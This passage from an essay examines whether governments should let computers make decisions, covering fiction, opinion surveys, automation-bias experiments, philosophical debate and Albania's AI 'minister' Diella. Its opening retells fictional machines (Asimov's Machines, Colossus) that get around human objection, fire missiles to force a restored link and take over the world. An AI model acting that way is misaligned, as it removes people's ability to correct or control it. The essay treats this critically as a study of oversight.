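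Byerley finds this horrible. Calvin replies that people never controlled their future anyway, since economic forces and the fortunes of war had always decided it. She has a point, because no minister ever controlled the business cycle. But the story is benign only because Asimov makes it impossible for the Machines to harm humanity. If the Machines had a bad objective, the same method of getting around disobedience would be disastrous, and people would no longer be able to correct them.

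In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the American government hands its nuclear weapons to a computer sealed inside a mountain. Its designers have made sure nobody can interfere with it, so that neither an enemy nor a nervous president can weaken the deterrent. Colossus finds that the Soviet Union has built a similar machine, and the two start communicating. When the governments cut the connection, the machines fire missiles until it is restored. They then take over the world and promise to run it well.

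*Colossus* is more frightening than Asimov's story but less relevant to the question of habit, because the government deliberately gives up its power to overrule the machine in a single afternoon. It has more in common with Kahn's doomsday machine. Asimov's story is closer to what Michael feared, since everyone keeps their job and their formal right to object.

Ascher, a mathematician who surveyed science fiction about computers in 1962, found that machines turning on their makers no longer seemed to be a major theme. More stories were about people's responsibility for decisions. In one, people have forgotten how their computers work and are amazed when a man multiplies with pencil and paper. Writing about real computers, Ascher thought the final decision was "merely a last obvious step" once somebody had written the program and chosen which facts counted, even though people say that the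 machine only gathers information and a human being decides. If she was right, overruling the machine at that stage may not change much.

### What people told pollsters

The first large American survey of attitudes toward computers took place in 1963. Robert Lee, who published the results in 1970, found two sets of beliefs among about 3,000 adults, one that computers are useful tools and the other that they are awesome thinking machines. The two were independent, so people who welcomed computers in science and industry were about as likely as others to find them unsettling.

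In 1971 the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS) and *Time* magazine surveyed about 1,000 adults. *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972), probably describing the same survey, reports that a majority of Americans thought computers were making life better. Social Survey Research Centre's *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972) reports on a Canadian government survey that dealt more directly with judgement. In that survey, 53 percent saw almost no limit to what computers could do, and 35 percent said computers made some important decisions better than people. Only 16 percent thought of computers as intelligent, so some people were evidently willing to trust a machine's decisions without believing that it could think.

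In *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society*, Ahl (1976) compared the AFIPS results with answers from 843 people in the United States and Germany to a Creative Computing survey. Support for using computers to store and check credit records had fallen from 75 to 64 percent in four years. Ninety-two percent of adults in the later survey agreed that nobody could escape the influence of computers, almost the same share as in 1971. The comparison is rough because the later survey included Germans and a large share of students, and about a third of respondents had some training or experience with computers.

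Recent polls show that many people distrust decisions made by computers. Pew Research Center (2017) found that about three quarters of Americans would not want to apply for a job if a computer program chose among the applicants. *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms* (Pew Research Center, 2018) reports that majorities found it unacceptable to let algorithms make decisions with real consequences for people.

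These results seem to count against Michael and Burck, but they show only what people say before they have a machine to use. An early survey of people who worked with computers tends to support Michael and Burck. In *The computer and you*, Spinrad (1965) found that some feared their thinking would suffer, while the heaviest users were the most convinced that they would use computers more in future.

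### What people do

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence shows the advice is wrong. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in 1999 by having 80 students fly a simulated aircraft and watch its instruments. Half the students had a computer that told them when something needed attention. The computer was usually right, but the researchers had told everyone that the instruments were always right.

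When the computer missed a problem that was visible on the instruments, students with the computer responded correctly only 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without one. Students with the computer also followed about 65 percent of its recommendations that the instruments contradicted.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had already found in 1998 that professional airline crews made errors similar to the students'. In a simulator, pilots shut down a healthy engine because of a false fire message, and many of them later remembered other signs of fire that had not been there. Later experiments found that two people working together made about as many of these errors as one, so requiring a second signature may give governments little protection. Holding people accountable for the accuracy of their decisions did reduce the errors.

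Habit could produce this behaviour even in careful people. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. An official objects to 80 percent of the bad ones and, by mistake, to 5 percent of the good ones. That makes 8 correct objections and about 50 mistaken ones. If the machine improves until only 1 recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, and the official judges as well as before, fewer than 1 in 60 of his objections will be correct. His colleagues will soon see him as a nuisance, and he may start to agree with them. But if the one bad recommendation would start a war, the 50 needless objections are worth tolerating.

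People also distrust machines, sometimes too much. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed in 2015 that people became less willing to use an algorithm after watching it make mistakes, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that ordinary people gave advice more weight if they thought it came from an algorithm. National security professionals relied on algorithmic advice less than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts worse.

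Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn looked for both tendencies in a 2024 study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and could change their answer after getting advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little were most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A minister who has had a few briefings on AI is probably among those who know a little.

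People therefore seem most likely to distrust machines when they judge them in the abstract, have just seen one fail, or consider themselves experts on the question. They are more likely to defer when the machine has a good record and checking it takes effort, especially if they have other work to do. Most government offices are closer to the second case. The officers who doubted the false missile warnings are an important exception, but they had direct lines to the radar sites and a very strong reason to use them.

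Conversational AI hasn't made people more careful. In a 2026 study, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania gave people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set to give right or wrong answers. Compared with people who had no assistant, participants scored 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback didn't remove the effect.

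Data from everyday use are a little more encouraging. In February 2026 Anthropic reported on users of its programming tool, which can ask permission before each action. New users let it act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. They had moved from approving every step to watching for trouble. Programmers can usually see a mistake quickly and undo it, which makes this kind of supervision much easier for them than for a treasury or an air-defence command.

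Airports partly solve the problem of rare errors by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff check, so that the staff regularly have something to find. If managers planted 20 bad recommendations among the official's 1,000, about a quarter of his objections would be correct instead of fewer than 1 in 60, and he would have a reason to keep looking. This would be fairly safe in a tax office, as long as somebody removed the planted cases afterwards. It would be much riskier in missile warning, where the false alarm of November 1979 began with exercise data that looked exactly like an attack.

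## Are there decisions a computer should never make?

Keeping officials alert enough to overrule a machine is worthwhile only for decisions they should make themselves. Between 1960 and 1979, four American academics tried to work out which decisions those are, and they reached very different conclusions.

A national budget is a good test of their answers because it involves almost every kind of decision. Somebody has to forecast income tax revenue, raise pensions when prices go up, judge whether a drop in revenue is the start of a recession, and decide whether the country needs a hospital more than a warship.

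### Simon's moving line

Simon (1960), in *The New Science of Management Decision*, distinguished programmed decisions from nonprogrammed ones. A decision is programmed if it comes up repeatedly and somebody has worked out a procedure for it, such as reordering paper when the cupboard is half empty. It is nonprogrammed if it is new or complicated enough that no procedure exists. Simon took the word "programmed" from computing, but a clerk who follows a manual also makes programmed decisions. He saw the two kinds as the ends of a range, with most real decisions in between.

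His case for machines assumes that people make even their most difficult decisions with fairly ordinary methods, such as breaking a problem into parts and checking whether each step brings the goal closer. It also assumes that researchers can discover these methods and write them as programs. If both assumptions are true, no kind of decision is permanently closed to computers. Simon and Newell were very confident about this, claiming in 1958 that machines would handle the whole range of human problems "in the visible future". The philosopher James Moor quotes their claim in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979).

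Part of the budget has crossed Simon's line. The US Congress used to vote on each increase in Social Security pensions, but since 1975 they have risen automatically with prices. Congress replaced its judgement with a formula, which is easier than writing a program to imitate that judgement, the method Simon had in mind. It was also risky, because the first formula counted inflation twice for people who hadn't yet retired, and Congress had to replace it in 1977.

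Simon's argument is about what computers can do. Even if a program could settle a question in a second, a parliament might still have good reasons to debate it every year.

### Dreyfus and the missing situation

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, rejected Simon's premises in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). His argument goes roughly like this:

1. To decide well, a person has to see which of countless facts matter in the situation at hand.
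2. People do this by grasping the situation as a whole, with the help of their bodies, habits and culture. They can't be doing it with rules alone, since a rule about which facts matter would need another rule about when to apply it, and so on.
3. A digital computer can only apply rules to separate facts.
4. Computers will therefore fail at decisions that depend on this grasp.

On Dreyfus's view, a treasury can safely leave the pension formula and the arithmetic to a computer, but somebody who knows the country has to interpret the revenue figures. Suppose income-tax receipts fall by 5 percent in April because the government has moved the filing deadline to May. An experienced official remembers the change and ignores the fall. A program with no information about the new deadline treats the fall as a sign of recession and recommends borrowing. Programmers can add a rule about deadlines, but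 that rule won't help if a postal strike delays payments the next year.

Seymour Papert had already replied to Dreyfus's earlier papers in a 1968 MIT memo subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*. He made fun of Dreyfus's suggestion that a mechanical arm run by a digital computer was unlikely to move fast enough to play ping-pong. A robot at Bell Labs was playing it by the late 1980s. Dreyfus had also been scathing about chess programs, and in 1967 he lost a game to one written at MIT. He protested that he had only described the programs of the time. That was fair as far as chess goes, but his book concluded that significant progress in AI as a whole was "extremely unlikely".

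Moor thought the argument from early failures was weak because people could use it against any young science. He took the second premise more seriously. He agreed that people grasp a situation without noticing any analysis, and gave an example: "Christopher Columbus had global recognition which no computer has ever had". Readers get the pun at once. But a process we don't notice may still be a computation, so the premise doesn't show that machines can't do the same.

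Language models can now explain that pun, which they learned to do from an enormous number of examples instead of hand-written rules. Dreyfus was probably right that programmers would never capture this kind of understanding in explicit rules, but wrong to think that this ruled out computers.

### Weizenbaum's moral limit

Weizenbaum thought some decisions should stay with people however intelligent computers became. In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, where he also warned about programs that nobody understands, he wrote that he saw no way to set a limit on how intelligent a computer could become in principle.

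He distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding is a kind of calculation, in which a person or machine works out the answer from a given goal and rules. Choosing takes judgement, which draws on feelings and experience as well as reasons. If a program cuts the disability allowance and people ask why, the explanation leads back through its formulas to a number that somebody typed in. A minister asked the same question may have to say that she chose to make the cut, and then defend herself.

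He argues that some choices need a wisdom that people get only from living a human life, for example by being ill, raising children or fearing prison. A computer has not lived one, so he concludes that people shouldn't let it make those choices, however intelligent it is. His main examples are the decisions of judges and psychiatrists. In a passage that Moor quotes, he accepts that computers may reach "correct" decisions in some such cases, but says they do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

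Weizenbaum's rule would still let the treasury use computers for much of its work, such as forecasting revenue, calculating pensions and finding the cheapest way to build a hospital that parliament had already chosen. It would not let the treasury use them to weigh disabled people's incomes against a warship, even if voters liked the result.

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who gave AI its name, reviewed Weizenbaum's book under the title "An Unreasonable Book". McCarthy had once asked Weizenbaum what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer, and in the book Weizenbaum called the question "a monstrous obscenity". McCarthy thought that moralising that is both vehement and vague invites authoritarian abuse. He thought using a program as a psychotherapist would be moral if it cured people, though he doubted that computer science was capable of this.

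McCarthy also suggested that a struggle over appointments and tenure at MIT lay behind Weizenbaum's book. Weizenbaum (1976) called this bizarre and "simply indecent". He said McCarthy had also misread him by listing among the book's main points that computers can't be made to reason as powerfully as people. To the extent that the book had one main point, he wrote, it was that no single way of seeing the world, whether computing, science, religion or politics, is enough to understand it.

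Some of their colleagues were more patient with the book. In March 1976 Ben Kuipers, then at MIT, sent McCarthy notes on its good points. Kuipers (1976), in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, found "important concerns which are obscured by harsh and sometimes shrill accusations". Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, thought even experts could benefit from the challenge to sharpen their moral criteria.

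McCarthy was right that Weizenbaum's book is vague. He gave examples but no test, so a reader can't tell whether he would let a computer decide who gets a kidney machine or who qualifies for unemployment benefit. But McCarthy's test works only if people agree on what counts as a cure. Doctors and patients usually do, while the parties in a parliament disagree about what a budget should achieve.

Moor's reply to Weizenbaum has a similar weakness. He pointed out that a doctor from abroad may treat people better than anyone in the village, and that a computer can be good at choosing antibiotics without ever having had an infection. That answers Weizenbaum only when competence is all that matters, and sometimes it isn't. Many countries use jurors, even though they know much less law than judges, because people care who judges them.

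### Moor's tests

Moor treated the question as mostly a matter of evidence. He distinguished the ability to make a decision from the power to make it. Many people are able to make an American president's decisions, but only the president has the power to. Governments can give a computer power whenever they like, and Moor wanted them to find out first how well it could make the decisions.

The evidence Moor asked for depends on the decision. When the standards are clear, as in betting on horses, a record of picking winners is enough, even without reasons. Reasons matter more when the standards are fuzzy, as in grading essays. Moor's example was MYCIN, a Stanford program with more than 200 rules that recommended drugs for bacterial infections and could explain how it reached its conclusions. In an early evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75 percent of cases.

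He considered three general rules and rejected them all:

- *Computers should never make decisions that people want to make.* Patients may be better off if a program makes a diagnosis that their doctors would have liked to make themselves.
- *Computers should never make decisions that people make better.* Some work is so dangerous or boring that it would be worth accepting slightly worse decisions to spare people from it.
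- *Computers should never make decisions that people can't override.* If computers drove cars safely and accidents soared whenever people took over, it would be better not to let them take over.

The car example is convincing because cars make millions of trips, so people could find out fairly quickly whether drivers who took over did more harm than good. There is no such record for nuclear weapons or thirty-year plans.

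Moor kept one prohibition, that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are or which of them come first. We can judge every other decision by whether it serves those goals, but we have nothing further to judge the goals by.

Under Moor's approach, a treasury could hand over revenue forecasting once a program had a good record, since anyone can compare a forecast with the revenue collected. It could let a program choose between two road schemes if the program gave reasons that engineers could examine. Parliament would keep the choice between hospitals and warships. Moor thought that barring computers from setting basic goals would hardly limit them, because people rarely change those goals. Goals such as health and safety do rarely change, but governments change the priorities among them every year, and a budget consists largely of those priorities.

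Values are also hard to keep out of the parts that look technical. Deborah Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, argues that Moor's prohibition can't work because values are intertwined with the way computers make decisions. Suppose parliament tells a program to buy as much health as possible with $100 million, and the money could give either 500 elderly patients another 4 years each or 100 children another 60 (the figures are invented). The first option saves five times as many lives, and the second adds three times as many years of life. Parliament has chosen health as its goal, but whoever decides whether the program counts lives or years decides which patients are treated. A careful programmer could send that question back to parliament, though a whole budget would contain thousands like it.

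Moor saw that people can easily misdescribe what a computer has decided. He imagined a company announcing that its computer had decided on a 20 percent layoff, when the computer had only identified the employees with the least seniority. A finance minister could likewise attribute her spending cuts to a computer.

### If the machine were perfect

If a budget program had forecast revenue almost exactly for twenty years, explained every figure in plain language and never broken down, Dreyfus would have to withdraw his objection, since he predicted that nobody would build such a program. Most of the complaints about bad data, faulty chips and unreadable programs would no longer apply, and neither would Moor's doubts about the program's competence.

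Weizenbaum would still object, because he never said that the machine would get the wrong answer. Moor would still want people to set the priorities, and Wiener would still worry about bad scoring rules.

People who oppose handing a decision to a computer should therefore say whether they would accept a perfect computer. If they would, better engineering, or just more time, could resolve their objection. If they wouldn't, the machine's mistakes are irrelevant, and citing them weakens their case because the next version may not make those mistakes.

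### Someone to blame

A further objection that better machines wouldn't remove concerns answerability:

1. People who are subject to public power are entitled to have someone they can question, blame and remove.
2. They can't do this to a computer in any way that matters. They can switch it off, but it has nothing to lose.
3. So a person must hold every public power, whatever machine does the work.

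A slide widely shared online, said to come from a 1979 IBM training course, makes the same point about companies: a computer "can never be held accountable", so it must never make a management decision. Also in 1979, Moor wrote, "One cannot sue a computer." Samuel had held the programmer responsible, but voters can't remove a programmer. Moor concluded that people have a continuing duty to ask how competent the computer is and why it should make the decision at all, and he worried that economic pressure would stop them from asking.

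The second premise is open to challenge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* mentions two uses of assigning responsibility: settling who should be punished or pay compensation, and preventing future problems. Engineers can often stop a program from repeating a mistake more reliably than a scandal can stop a minister from repeating one. If prevention were the only purpose of blame, a well-maintained program might do better than a politician. But engineers take their instructions from whoever is in office, whereas voters can remove a government and choose who gives the instructions next.

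Existing governments don't fully satisfy the first premise either. Judges and central bankers are deliberately hard to remove. They are still answerable to some degree, because somebody appointed them and they have to give reasons in public. The argument includes no standard for how answerable a decision-maker must be.

For the budget, this argument is more permissive than Weizenbaum's or Moor's, because a minister could let a program draft everything, including the priorities, if she then presented the budget as her own and could lose her job over it. But it is also stricter, because her approval means little unless she can find out what the program did and has time to refuse. Otherwise she would be taking the blame for somebody else's decision. Clifford Johnson made a similar complaint about the president in his lawsuit over launch on warning.

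### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, he said it would manage and award all public tenders and make them "100%" free of corruption. His reasons, quoted in MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*, were that it never sleeps, doesn't need to be paid and "has no personal interests".

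Diella had started in January 2025 as an assistant on the government's website for public services. By September it had handled 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal, according to the government's description in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella*. The same description called it the Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, but these tasks involve decisions at the most programmed end of Simon's range.

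Diella's title had little legal basis. Two presidential decrees, of 12 and 15 September 2025, appointed Rama and his ministers. 24 ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"* (2026) explains that both decrees also made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Neither decree made Diella a member of the cabinet.

Nobody seems to have reported Diella awarding a public contract. A year after the announcement, the head of the procurement agency told reporters that the project was "still in development" and that her colleagues had barely finished writing its technical specifications, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026). Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating the agency that built and runs Diella over allegations that officials had rigged tenders for a criminal group. The agency's director had been charged and placed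 under house arrest. There was no sign that anyone had used Diella to rig the tenders.

Rama's promise would be doubtful even if the system worked, because software can apply its rules correctly and still produce a corrupt result. In a made-up tender, firm A scores 90 out of 100 for price and 60 for experience, while firm B scores 70 and 85. If price counts for 60 percent, A wins by 78 points to 76. If price counts for half, B wins by 77.5 to 75. An official whom B has bribed only has to change the weights before the tender opens, and B will win without any further interference.

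Diella has no personal interests, which Rama presented as its great advantage. It can't gain from a bribe, but this also means nobody can hold it to account, because it loses nothing by making a bad award.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees about Diella. The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. It held that the decrees contained no general rules it could review in this way, and that the members had no standing to bring a dispute over the division of powers. It therefore didn't rule on the merits.

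The court did, however, call Diella a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, so it could not be a minister. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës"* (2026), the court added that a technological system can't create, transfer or replace public powers, and that responsibility for anything done through AI always stays with the official who holds the power by law. This is very close to the conclusion of the argument from answerability. Two judges dissented and wanted to decide the merits. They argued that a minister has to be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, and that calling Diella a minister was more than a matter of image.

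The ruling means that Albanian officials can't legally blame the software for a bad award, but it doesn't specify which official a losing bidder can hold responsible. The decrees make Rama responsible for running the system, but he won't review individual bids himself, and ABC Color reported that nobody had named a particular person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions.

On 17 November 2026 Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, which would work alongside Diella on procurement, as Kokonozi (2026) reports in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*. By then the plans had become more modest. According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, AI would analyse risks and prepare documents. Those tasks are at the lower end of the scale of delegation. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* reports that Rama also promised that losing bidders could check every page by hand.
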